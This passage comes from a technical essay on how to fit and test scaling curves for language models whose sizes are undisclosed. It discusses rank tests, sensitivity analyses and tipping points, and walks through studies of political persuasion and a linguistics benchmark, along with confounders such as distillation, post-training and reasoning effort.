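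The order of the models can also depend on the reasoning effort setting. Opus 4.6 scored 0.286 at low effort and 0.438 at high effort, mostly because it answered more often. At low effort it returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects, compared with 15 at high effort. The main comparison uses medium effort for every model with that setting. If Opus had been run at low effort and Sonnet at medium, Sonnet, the smaller tier, would have scored higher.

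Giordano and Razniewski also compared models across families. They fitted a log-linear law to only the ten open-weight models and found a correlation of 0.81 between score and log size and a ρ of 0.86. Their chart shows the closed models as hollow points at order-of-magnitude estimates of their sizes. This is a good way to handle guesses, since readers can see where the closed models might be without the guesses affecting the slope.

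A second calculation, which includes all 20 models, does use the guessed sizes and gives a correlation of 0.77 and a ρ of 0.72. Switching to ranks protects less against errors in those guesses here than it does within a family. We can guess that Opus is larger than Haiku without a parameter count, but ranking Haiku against GPT-5 mini or Grok 4.3 requires an estimate.

### Do names and prices give the right order?

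Every rank test within a closed family assumes that higher tiers are larger. This mostly holds in open families. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger than V4 Flash, and GLM-4.5 is larger than GLM-4.5-Air. For closed models, the best evidence comes from *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, whose lower bounds follow the product tiers within each generation. However, Nikolić could not test the Gemini Pro models, because their reasoning cannot be switched off, so his results do not cover the pair that came out in the wrong order in BeQu.

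Tier names are a less reliable guide to relative size across generations. Nikolić's curve gives 144 billion parameters for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 207 billion for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is newer but nominally from a lower tier. These estimates are too rough to prove that the Flash-Lite model is larger, but they are a reason not to assume it is smaller.

A higher tier can also be the same model as a lower one, run with more computing time. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares the wrong answers that models give about obscure facts. Two models trained separately seldom give the same wrong answer, and the median rate of agreement is zero for pairs from different developers. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong, they gave the same answer 56% of the time, which suggests that they have the same weights. A researcher who treated Pro as a fourth size would probably be counting one model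 twice.

Using price as a proxy for size would make this mistake worse. GPT-5.2 Pro costs 12 times as much per input token as GPT-5.2 but scores only 0.8 percentage points higher on Li's test of obscure facts, which corresponds to 12% more parameters under his formula. Prices are even less useful for ranking models from different developers. In BeQu's price data, DeepSeek V3.2 costs $0.42 per million output tokens and Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $5. Yet the DeepSeek model, with roughly 670 billion parameters, is almost certainly larger, since the query-based estimates for Haiku are 99 billion or less.

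An outsider can reasonably assume that Opus 4.6 is larger than Sonnet 4.6, but can't be sure. Li estimates that Opus has about 1.6 trillion parameters and Sonnet 766 billion, but his 90% bands overlap widely. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, these estimates alone make it about 77% likely that Opus is larger. The probability would be higher if the two estimates share much of their error, as estimates for models from one family may. The names, the prices and Nikolić's bounds also suggest that Opus is larger.

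### Using rank in place of size

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used no size estimates. They had models answer a 30-question moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, and asked every question ten times. A model's susceptibility is how much its answers differ between characters, and its robustness is how consistent they are when it plays the same character repeatedly.

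The researchers ranked the models by size within seven series, such as GPT-4.1 nano, mini and full. They estimated that susceptibility rises by 0.056 with each step up in rank, with a standard error of 0.035 and a p-value of 0.15, so the data are compatible with no effect. An early version of the paper described a clear size effect on susceptibility. The revised version calls the trend mild, which still overstates the evidence.

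A simple count of pairs leads to much the same conclusion:

| Series | Susceptibility, from lowest to highest rank | Pairs in rising order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet) | 0.747, 0.751 | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek (V3, V3.1) | 0.698, 0.794 | 1 of 1 |
| GPT-4.1 (nano, mini, full) | 0.723, 0.827, 0.821 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o (mini, full) | 0.663, 0.793 | 1 of 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash-Lite, Flash) | 0.809, 1.043 | 1 of 1 |
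| Grok 4 (Fast, full) | 0.915, 0.773 | 0 of 1 |
| Llama 4 (Scout, Maverick) | 0.667, 0.706 | 1 of 1 |

Seven of the nine pairs rise, and at least that many would rise by chance about one time in ten. The DeepSeek pair should not really count because, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge, V3.1 is a later version of V3, not a larger tier. Without it, six of eight pairs rise, and at least that many would rise by chance about one time in six. On robustness, only four of the nine pairs rise, which is consistent with the researchers' finding that size has no systematic effect on it.

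Replacing sizes with ranks makes the p-value independent of the size ratios, but converting the slope into an effect of size still requires knowing those ratios. The estimated slope of 0.056 per rank would be 0.08 per tenfold increase in parameters if each step were a fivefold increase, and 0.19 if each step were a doubling. The ranks can also be wrong. If Grok 4 Fast turned out to be larger than Grok 4, the estimated slope would grow by half, to 0.084 per rank.

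### Comparing two tests on the same models

A researcher can also compare how strongly two abilities depend on size without knowing any sizes. Between the same two tiers, each slope is the gain in score divided by the logarithm of the size ratio. That logarithm is the same for both tests, so it cancels:

slope on test A / slope on test B = gain on test A / gain on test B

In Lail and Markham's results for GPT-5.4, averaging eight judgements cut the full model's lead over nano from about 20 points to 10. Averaging therefore halves the slope, whether the full model is 3 times or 300 times as large as nano.

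With three tiers, the same reasoning applies to the curve's bend. The BeQu score rises by 0.135 from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and by 0.026 from Sonnet to Opus 4.6, so the first gain is 5.2 times the second. On Li's test of obscure facts, the three models score 47.1%, 70.0% and 75.1%, so the first gain is 4.5 times the second, though only the larger two used a thinking step. Whatever the sizes are, the BeQu curve therefore flattens slightly more, or steepens slightly less, than the curve for Li's test, but the scores alone don't show whether either curve flattens.

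### Why scores alone cannot show the shape

Suppose that the scores in a family rise from tier to tier and that nobody knows the sizes. Pick any number a and any positive number b, and give each model the size

N = 10^((score − a)/b)

Taking the logarithm of both sides and rearranging gives

score = a + b log₁₀ N

If the sizes are free, we can choose them so that every model lies exactly on a straight line of score against log size, with any positive slope b. Models with higher scores then get larger sizes, so the sizes also follow the order of the tiers. This works for any number of tiers and any rising scores, so rising scores cannot count against a log-linear law when the sizes are free.

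A researcher can also fit other rising curves, such as a power law or an S-shaped curve, by choosing the size at which the curve reaches each model's score, provided the scores lie within the curve's range. The same scores can therefore fit diminishing, constant or accelerating returns perfectly.

For the Claude scores, choosing a slope of 0.1 and a size of 20 billion parameters for Haiku gives about 450 billion for Sonnet and 815 billion for Opus. A slope of 0.2 gives 95 billion and 128 billion. Both sets of sizes put the three scores on a straight line.

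Without knowing the sizes, we can use the scores only to rule out the claim that larger models score higher. Gemini 3 Flash scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on BeQu, so if Pro is the larger model, no choice of sizes will place both on a rising curve.

### When limits on the sizes are enough

A researcher who knows a range for each size can establish diminishing returns if the lowest possible slope from the small to the middle tier exceeds the highest possible slope from the middle to the large one:

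gain₁ / log₁₀(max N₂ / min N₁) > gain₂ / log₁₀(min N₃ / max N₂)

To establish diminishing returns, a researcher must show that the lowest possible slope from the small tier to the middle tier is above the highest possible slope from the middle tier to the large tier. Both of these slopes use the largest possible size for the middle tier, so there is only one worst case to check. The size ranges for the middle and large tiers must not overlap, because if those models could be almost the same size, the second slope would have no upper limit. To establish accelerating returns, the researcher must show that the highest possible first slope is below the lowest possible second slope.

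Known sizes make the check easy. The Gemma 3 models in BeQu have 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which gives slopes of 0.23 and then 0.06 per tenfold increase. Their curve flattens. For Claude, the shape depends entirely on the assumed sizes:

| Assumed sizes of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Slope, Haiku to Sonnet | Slope, Sonnet to Opus | Apparent shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tier five times the last | 0.19 | 0.04 | Flattening |
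| Nikolić's lower bounds: 49, 405 and 433 billion | 0.15 | 0.90 | Steepening |
| Nikolić's curve before halving: 99, 563 and 866 billion | 0.18 | 0.14 | Slightly flattening |
| Li's formula: 28 billion, 766 billion and 1.6 trillion | 0.09 | 0.08 | Nearly straight |

The steepening in the second row comes from treating lower bounds as estimates. Sonnet's 405 billion is the ceiling of Nikolić's comparison test, and Opus also reached that ceiling. The 433 billion for Opus is half of its curve estimate. Halving Sonnet's curve estimate gives only 281 billion, so the ratio of 433 to 405 is almost no evidence of how much larger Opus is.

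Lower bounds alone cannot establish diminishing returns either, because that requires an upper bound on the middle tier's size. Using the last row as evidence is circular, because Li's sizes are estimated from scores on another test of factual knowledge.

For the Claude scores, the condition becomes

min N₃ / max N₂ > (max N₂ / min N₁)^0.19

where 0.19 is the second gain divided by the first. This is less demanding than it may look:

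| If Sonnet is at most this many times as large as Haiku | Opus must be at least this many times as large as Sonnet |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.4 |

These thresholds are calculated as if the scores were exact. Across five runs, GPT-5.4's score had a standard deviation of 0.012. If the Claude scores vary as much, each gain is uncertain by nearly 0.02. In the worst case, the first gain would be 0.117 and the second 0.044, and the threshold for a tenfold ratio would rise from 1.6 to 2.4.

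The published estimates don't meet even the easier version. Li's 90% bands overlap, running from 240 billion to 2.5 trillion parameters for Sonnet and from 503 billion to 5.1 trillion for Opus. Nikolić's curve estimates for the two models also overlap if either can be wrong by a factor of two. Giordano and Razniewski observe that the step from the smallest to the middle model brings the biggest improvement in the Claude, GPT and Gemma families. That is true of the tiers on sale, but it is evidence of diminishing returns only for Gemma, whose sizes are known.

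## What can a sensitivity analysis show?

Researchers who don't know the sizes of closed models can still run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other plausible sizes to see whether the conclusion changes. A paper may report the outcome in one sentence saying that the results are robust. How informative this is depends on which sizes the researchers tried and which claim they checked.

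### A procedure

The imaginary family can illustrate the steps. Its models have assumed sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters and scores of 50, 60 and 70, which gives a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in size.

1. Write down the exact claim first. "Larger tiers score higher" and "each tenfold increase adds at least 8 points" can get different verdicts from the same data.

2. Give each closed model a range of sizes and name the source of both ends. The range should cover all the credible estimates, not only the band around one of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, Li's band runs from about 500 billion to 5 trillion parameters, and anyone who also trusts the price regression has to go up to 150 trillion. Sizes inferred from one test shouldn't go into a study of scores on a similar test, because the reasoning would be circular.

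3. Refit the curve at many points across each range. The ends alone can mislead, because the slope may peak between them. If the middle tier could have anywhere from 33 to 300 billion parameters, both ends give a slope of 9.3, while 100 billion gives 10. Someone who tried only the ends would conclude that the middle tier's size makes no difference.

4. Make the errors in the small and large tiers oppose each other. Raising every size by the same factor is too easy a test, because it leaves the slope unchanged. Shrink the smallest tier while enlarging the largest, and then do the reverse.

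5. Draw sizes at random thousands of times, letting models from one family share part of their error. With a threefold 90% band and independent errors, 90% of the slopes in the example fall between roughly 7 and 14. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval narrows to about 8.6 to 11.7. Nobody knows the right correlation for a closed family, so it makes sense to report several.

6. Refit without the closed models, if the study also includes open-weight ones. A claim that survives this doesn't depend on the guessed sizes.

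7. Report the tipping point, which is the smallest error in the assumed sizes that would overturn the claim.

The spread of the random draws in step 5 shows how uncertain the slope is, but their average is not a better estimate, because the assumed sizes already contain errors and the draws add more, which tends to flatten the line further. The researcher must also decide what to do with draws that reverse the order of two tiers. If Li's bands for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 have independent errors, Sonnet comes out larger in about 23% of draws. Discarding those draws means assuming that Opus is larger, and the paper should state that assumption.

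### Tipping points

The tipping point depends heavily on the claim. In the next table, every size estimate in the imaginary family can be off by up to the same factor, each in whichever direction most weakens the claim.

| Claim | Error factor that overturns it |
|---|---|
| The slope is positive | 10 |
| Each tenfold increase in size adds at least 5 points | 7.3 |
| The score rises with size at every step | 3.2 |
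| Each tenfold increase in size adds at least 8 points | 1.7 |
| The gain per tenfold increase in the upper half is more than half the gain in the lower half | 1.5 |

The first figure is easy to check. The slope of this family is positive as long as the largest tier is larger than the smallest. Their assumed sizes differ by a factor of 100, so their true sizes would be equal if the largest were overestimated by a factor of 10 and the smallest underestimated by the same factor. Neighbouring tiers differ by a factor of 10, so opposite errors of the square root of 10, or about 3.2, would make them equal.

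For the last claim, suppose the true sizes are about 15, 68 and 1,470 billion. Each assumed size is wrong by a factor of only 1.5, but the gain per tenfold increase in size is 15 points between the smallest and middle models and 7.5 between the middle and largest. A researcher who trusts the estimates to within a factor of three can keep the first three claims in the table but not the last two.

Errors in the scores would lower all these tipping points. But a tier's estimated size could be off by much more than a factor of 10 without reversing the slope if the other tiers' estimates are off in the same direction.

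### Twenty-four models and 25,982 people

A large experiment on political persuasion shows how a claim can hold even if the size estimates for closed models are wrong. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which was run in April and May 2024. In it, 24 models wrote short messages on ten American policy issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Participants read one message or none, then rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. A message's persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between its readers and the people who read nothing.

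Twenty-two of the models were open-weight models from the Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon families, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained them all further on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which already had their developers' own post-training.

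The effect rose by 1.26 points (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size. A tenfold increase in size is 2.30 such units, so the effect rose by 2.9 points (1.5 to 4.3) per tenfold increase.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues assumed that each of the two closed models in their study had 300 billion parameters, which they called a conservative lower bound. They then tried larger values, up to and beyond 1 trillion, and got "substantively similar results". The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), also mentions unconfirmed reports of around 1.7 trillion parameters and repeats part of the analysis at that size.

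The slope hardly changes because it depends mostly on the open models, whose sizes are known and span a thousandfold range. The published line predicts that a model with 1 trillion parameters will be about 1.5 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, since 1.26 × ln(1,000/300) is 1.52. Moving the two closed models to 1 trillion therefore leaves them about 1.5 points below that line, which lowers the slope only a little because the fit also includes the other 22 models.

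The known sizes of the models in those five families make a rough reconstruction possible. It assumes that all 24 models lie exactly on the published line when the closed ones have 300 billion parameters, and that every model counts equally.

| Assumed size of both closed models | Refitted slope per tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 3.1 |
| 300 billion | 2.9 |
| 1 trillion | 2.6 |
| 1.7 trillion | 2.5 |
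| 10 trillion | 2.1 |

All these slopes lie well inside the published confidence interval. Halving the original slope would require both closed models to have almost 600 trillion parameters, about 2,000 times the assumed figure. No increase in their assumed size can make the slope negative, because the closed models would still be larger and more persuasive than the average open one.

Equal weighting probably understates the influence of the closed models. The researchers divided the readers of AI messages evenly among four size groups, so each closed model had seven times as many readers as each of the 14 smallest models. The closed models' effects are therefore estimated more precisely and count for more in the fit. But counting each closed model double in the reconstruction still gives a slope of about 2.4 at 1.7 trillion parameters.

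The researchers also refitted the line with a separate intercept for each model family, and their main result held, which is even better evidence. In such a fit, only size differences within a family can affect the slope. If GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are each the only member of their family, their intercepts absorb their scores completely and they contribute nothing to the slope. They also contribute nothing if the researchers grouped them together, because both had an assumed size of 300 billion parameters. Either way, this check amounts to refitting without the closed models, so the finding that larger models write more persuasive messages doesn't depend on their assumed sizes.

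### Is there a plateau?

The study's better-known conclusion is that persuasiveness has "sharply diminishing returns" to size. This can mean two things, and errors in the estimated sizes could invalidate only one of them.

Under a log-linear law with a positive slope, each added parameter brings a smaller gain than the one before. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters brings the same gain as going from 70 to 700 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many. Any positive slope on a logarithmic axis implies this, so the claim of diminishing returns is about as well supported as the slope.

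The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that even the gain per tenfold increase shrinks, so that persuasiveness approaches a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues added terms that would let the line bend, but these were not statistically significant. They then compared five curves in an exploratory analysis, and the best fit by most measures was a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. Its average error in predicting a left-out model was 1.40 points, compared with 1.47 for the log-linear curve and 1.51 for a power law. It also had a better AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra constants, scoring 9.4 lower than the log-linear curve.

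When the researchers assumed 1.7 trillion parameters for the closed models instead of 300 billion, support for the log-logistic and logistic curves grew, with AIC advantages of roughly 15 to 25. They took this as a sign that the result was robust, but the larger estimate could hardly have weakened it. No open model in the study has more than 72 billion parameters, so the evidence for any plateau above that size comes only from the two closed models. Assuming that these models are larger spreads the same small gain in persuasiveness over a wider range of sizes, which makes the curve look flatter.

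The test that could overturn the plateau is to move them to the left. The original line predicts these gains over a 72-billion-parameter model:

| If a closed model has | Predicted gain |
|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters | 0.4 points |
| 300 billion | 1.8 points |
| 1.7 trillion | 4.0 points |

If the closed models had 100 billion parameters, they could be barely more persuasive than the largest open models without showing any plateau.

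Sizes below 300 billion are plausible, so 300 billion is not a safe lower bound for a claim about a ceiling. The study measures size in active parameters, but the figure of 1.7 trillion is a total for GPT-4. If GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, as rumoured, its active count would be much smaller. The study also used GPT-4 Turbo, which may be smaller than the original GPT-4, since its output tokens cost half as much.

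Forecasts depend even more on the choice of curve. Under the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be about 1.25 points more persuasive. The study's log-linear slope gives gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points. The researchers acknowledge that a power law would allow gains of perhaps 5 points, which could matter in an election.

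The assumed sizes also determine how far these forecasts extrapolate. A 3-trillion-parameter model would be ten times as large as the closed models if they had 300 billion parameters, but less than twice as large if they had 1.7 trillion. In the second case, a small gain in persuasiveness would be much less surprising.

One of the study's results avoids most of these problems. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A reader who calls this a poor return on size has to assume only that Opus is far larger than that. The two models may still differ in persuasiveness, but that uncertainty comes from the number of participants and messages, not from the estimated size.

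### LALA and its three closed models

The persuasion study's result depends on the open models. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026) shows the opposite pattern. It tested 17 models on 236 questions about language and literature. One question is what a speaker means by "Drop the lore man", which could be a request to tell the backstory or to leave it out. Human experts scored each answer 0, 1 or 2.

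Fourteen of the 17 models were open-weight, with between 3 billion and 671 billion total parameters. The three closed models, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, took the top three places. Across all 17 models, size correlated with average score (r = 0.56, p = 0.019; rank correlation 0.68). After removing the closed models, the researchers found no significant correlation between size and any of their measures of answer quality. They conclude that the pattern depends on including the closed models and on the sizes assigned to them.

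The paper describes those sizes as estimates but doesn't give the values in its text, so readers cannot judge whether they are plausible or work out how wrong they would have to be to change the result. The researchers carried out only the sixth of the seven steps.

A small group of high-scoring models can produce a correlation like this on its own. On the questions used for the main comparisons, the closed models averaged about 66% of the maximum score and the open ones about 34%. Suppose that size had no relation at all to score among the 14 open models, and that the researchers gave each closed model the same large size. The scores reported for individual models suggest a standard deviation of roughly 15 points among the open ones. The overall correlation would then be approximately:

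| Size assigned to each closed model | r with raw parameter counts | r with log sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 671 billion | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1 trillion | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 3 trillion | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 10 trillion | 0.66 | 0.51 |

With 17 models, a correlation of about 0.48 is enough for significance at the 5% level. The reported 0.56 could therefore easily arise even if size had no effect among the open models, particularly if the researchers correlated scores with raw parameter counts, as their wording suggests. On that scale, three models with several trillion parameters lie so far from the rest that the correlation mostly reflects the difference between two clusters of points.

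### Why the open models do not show that size is irrelevant

We also can't conclude from the other 14 models that size has no effect. With so few models, a correlation must reach about 0.53 to be significant, which is a higher threshold than with 17. Even an observed correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.53 to 0.53.

Removing the closed models also narrows the range of sizes, which weakens the correlation even when the underlying relationship stays the same. Suppose the closed models have 3 trillion parameters each and the true correlation with log size across all 17 models is 0.56. If the same slope and scatter hold among the open models, their correlation would be about 0.48. A test on those 14 models would then find a significant correlation only about four times in ten, even though the effect is real.

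The published figures suggest that larger open models also tend to score higher. If all three closed models have assigned sizes above 671 billion parameters, they hold the top three ranks for both size and score. That would give a rank correlation of about 0.44 across all 17 models even if size and score were uncorrelated among the open ones. The reported correlation is 0.68, which requires a correlation of about 0.43 among the 14 open models. With so few models, this isn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval roughly −0.13 to 0.78).

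Two of the 14 open models also make a poor test of size because they are base models, which have had no post-training. DeepSeek V3 Base, tied for the largest open model at 671 billion parameters, scored only 2.7%, while the post-trained DeepSeek V3, which is the same size, scored 40.5%. Including the base version lowers the correlation between size and score for a reason unrelated to size. A fairer test would use only the 12 post-trained models.

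We can estimate how small the closed models would have to be for the rank correlation across all 17 models to lose significance, without using their assigned sizes. The correlation stays at about 0.68 as long as the three closed models have more than 671 billion parameters, whether they have 1 trillion or 50 trillion. If all three were between 235 billion and 671 billion, it would fall to about 0.5, on the edge of significance. Below 235 billion, it would probably lose significance. The rank correlation is therefore less sensitive to the exact guesses than the ordinary correlation. Its weakness is that so much of it depends on three models from three companies.

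The number of answers that earned partial credit had no significant correlation with size in either analysis. Foster and colleagues take this, together with the models' uneven results across subjects, as a sign that models acquire linguistic skills piecemeal in post-training. But partial credit is the middle of a three-point scale, so the lack of correlation is very little evidence about whether size matters. If larger models turn some zeros into ones and some ones into twos, the number of ones can stay the same while answers improve. In the full set of 17 models, the number of full-credit answers did rise with size (r = 0.70).

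### Problems that changing the sizes cannot reveal

A sensitivity analysis tests only the sizes the researcher chooses. If that range misses the true size, all the refits can give the same result and still be wrong. For example, the first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters with a roughly threefold band, so a researcher using that band would have tried sizes from about 3 to 29 trillion. The replication's estimate of 1.5 trillion lies outside that range. For Claude Opus 4.6, the bands estimated from obscure facts and from prices don't overlap, so at least one of them must miss the true size.

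Random draws can also make a wrong order look almost certain. Without a thinking step, Li's method puts DeepSeek V4 Pro below V4 Flash, which is actually the smaller model. If a researcher drew sizes from Li's 90% bands with independent errors, Pro would come out larger in only about 2% of draws.

Changing the estimated sizes also cannot separate the effect of size from that of anything that tends to come with it. In LALA, the closed models beat the average open model by about 31 points. The post-trained Ministral 3 14B Instruct beats its base version by 32 points, although both have 14 billion parameters. Differences in training can therefore produce a gap as large as the one that drives the correlation with size. Trying every size from 1 to 50 trillion parameters for the closed models would not show how much of their lead comes from training.

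The persuasion study controlled this better by giving its open models the same post-training, but the two closed models at the top of the range did not receive it. The researchers thought it unlikely that safety training might have made these two less persuasive, which could create a false plateau, because both readily wrote the political messages. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that, in a later study of persuasive conversations, two versions of one model differed more in persuasiveness than a hundredfold increase in training compute would predict.

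Even where the sizes are known, the slope may reflect whether models can complete the task rather than how well they argue. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point each for using mostly correct English, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models averaging two points or fewer had no persuasive effect, and both closed models earned the full three. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. They caution that their experiment was not designed to prove this explanation. If it is right, much of the slope comes from small models that failed to write a usable message, and models that already write one every time have little left to gain in this way.

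## What besides size differs between models of one family?

Besides size, developers vary the training data, training methods and default settings from one tier to the next. Exact parameter counts would therefore place each model correctly on the horizontal axis of a scaling curve, but they would not show that size caused the differences in score.

Let q be the number of points that a model gains for reasons other than its size. The log-linear law becomes

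score = a + b log₁₀ N + q

and a line fitted to score and size alone has

fitted slope = b + (rise in q per tenfold increase in size)

The imaginary family with 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters has a true slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If better training gives the largest tier six extra points, the fitted slope rises to 13. If the smallest tier gets them instead, it falls to 7. If the middle tier gets them, the slope stays at 10, but the gains between tiers change from 10 and 10 points to 16 and 4, which looks like sharply diminishing returns. Knowing the exact sizes would not reveal any of these errors.

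### Training data

Tiers sold at the same time may have training data that ends at different dates. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6 and July 2025 for Haiku 4.5. Opus may therefore answer questions about an event from autumn 2025 that is missing from Haiku's training data, whatever their sizes. A test with many recent facts would make scores appear to rise too steeply with size. The current tiers mostly avoid this problem, since Anthropic lists June 2026 for all four. The amount and mixture of text can still differ between models with the same end date.

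### Distillation

In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family, models of "Flash size and below" are trained this way, which significantly improves their quality. If only the smaller models in a family are distilled, they score higher than their size alone would predict, and the estimated slope of score against size is too flat.

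The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows how large the effect can be in an open-weight family. All the Qwen3 models had the same main training on about 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-32B and the 235-billion-parameter flagship then had a long post-training process that included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers on practice tasks. The dense models with 14 billion parameters or fewer instead learned from those two larger models.

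The Qwen team also post-trained one 8-billion-parameter model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by distillation. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it scored 67.6% after reinforcement learning and 74.4% after distillation, which took only a tenth of the computing time. The finished 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.4%. The slope between the two sizes is about 23 points per tenfold increase in parameters if the small model had reinforcement learning, but only about 12 if it had distillation. This comparison is rough because the two 8-billion-parameter versions trained only on mathematics and coding questions. Both had also gone through an earlier round of distillation, so a small model without any might have lagged further behind the large one.

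Researchers cannot correct for distillation by subtracting a standard bonus from the smaller tiers. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that larger teachers did not always produce better students. In one run with 300 billion training tokens, a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher gave better results than an 8-billion-parameter one. Teachers weaker than their students also helped, so a developer could distill its largest tier too, which would make the slope steeper.

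### Post-training

Post-training can bias the slope in either direction, depending on whether the smaller or larger models get the better version. The Qwen team re-released Qwen3-4B with new post-training, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 41.7% to 62.0%. The new score is higher than those of the original 8-billion-parameter model (39.3%) and 32-billion-parameter model (54.6%), both without a thinking step.

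### Reasoning effort

Many models can reason at length before they answer, and this often matters more than size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores on AIME 2024 with and without a thinking step, which produce very different slopes for the same two models:

| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Slope per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking: 73.8% | Thinking: 81.4% | 8 |
| No thinking: 25.0% | No thinking: 31.0% | 7 |
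| No thinking: 25.0% | Thinking: 81.4% | 62 |
| Thinking: 73.8% | No thinking: 31.0% | −47 |

More effort for the larger tier makes the slope too steep, and more effort for the smaller tier makes it too flat or even negative.

Closed models do not always allow the same reasoning setting for every tier. Anthropic lists thinking as "always on" for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 but not for Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, so a researcher who switches it off wherever possible would handicap only the two lower tiers. Choosing the same label for each model may not be enough either, because "medium" need not mean the same amount of reasoning in two different models. Claude Opus 5, for example, has five reasoning levels, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article by DeepLearning.AI. Gemini 2.5 offers better control because users can cap its thinking tokens. Google found that raising the cap improved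 the model's accuracy in mathematics, coding and science.

### Refusals and changing names

Safety rules can lower one tier's score without affecting its neighbours. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 models, used as judges of text, gave the same verdict when the instructions were reworded. One task was to choose which of two passages better answered a query about COVID-19. Claude Haiku refused none of these requests, Opus refused 5.1% and Sonnet 24.7%. Another 22% of Sonnet's answers were unusable.

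Sonnet's verdicts agreed across the two wordings only 58% of the time, compared with 93% for Haiku and 96% for Opus. This dip at the middle tier was probably caused mostly by refusals and unusable answers. When the largest tier refuses most often, the slope becomes too flat. That could easily happen in a biology test that includes Claude Fable 5, which does not respond on some biological subjects.

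A model's name can also refer to different models over time. In 2025, Anthropic explained that its "latest" names automatically switch to the newest version, usually within a week of its release. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated some tests through an agent harness, a program that lets a model carry out tasks, but the names Sonnet and Opus referred there to a later generation than the one they had tested directly. They could therefore compare only Haiku across both routes. Newer versions tend to score higher, so an unnoticed update steepens the slope if it affects the largest tier and flattens it if it affects the smallest.

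Two different models can also answer under one name on the same day. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* mentions that Opus serves as a fallback for Anthropic's premium models. If a lower tier answers some of the questions sent to a higher one, the measured performance gap between the tiers shrinks.

### The conversational persuasion study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had the same post-training with models that did not. It followed the single-message study and had many of the same researchers. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political positions.

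A model told to argue for one position talked with a participant for two to ten turns. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. As in the single-message study, the persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers measured scale by training compute, which depends on both model size and the amount of training text. They gave most of the open-weight models identical post-training on 100,000 example conversations. The other models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, had their developers' own post-training.

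| Models | Gain in persuasive effect per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Scale had a clear effect when post-training was the same, but no reliable effect among the developer-trained models. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024. A hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 points, based on the study's overall slope. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had an estimated 5.5 and 12 times as much training compute.

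OpenAI has not disclosed everything that changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, so the researchers had to assume that they differed only in post-training. The open models provide firmer evidence. Qwen1.5-72B had an effect of 6.3 points with the researchers' post-training and 8.7 with its developer's. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.83 points, matching that difference would take about 21 times as much compute.

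A further experiment used a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which replies would be most persuasive, to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. According to the supplement by Hackenburg and colleagues, this raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.9 to 9.0 points. The version with 405 billion parameters had a smaller effect, 7.6 points, without a reward model.

### Why was the slope among developer-trained models so weak?

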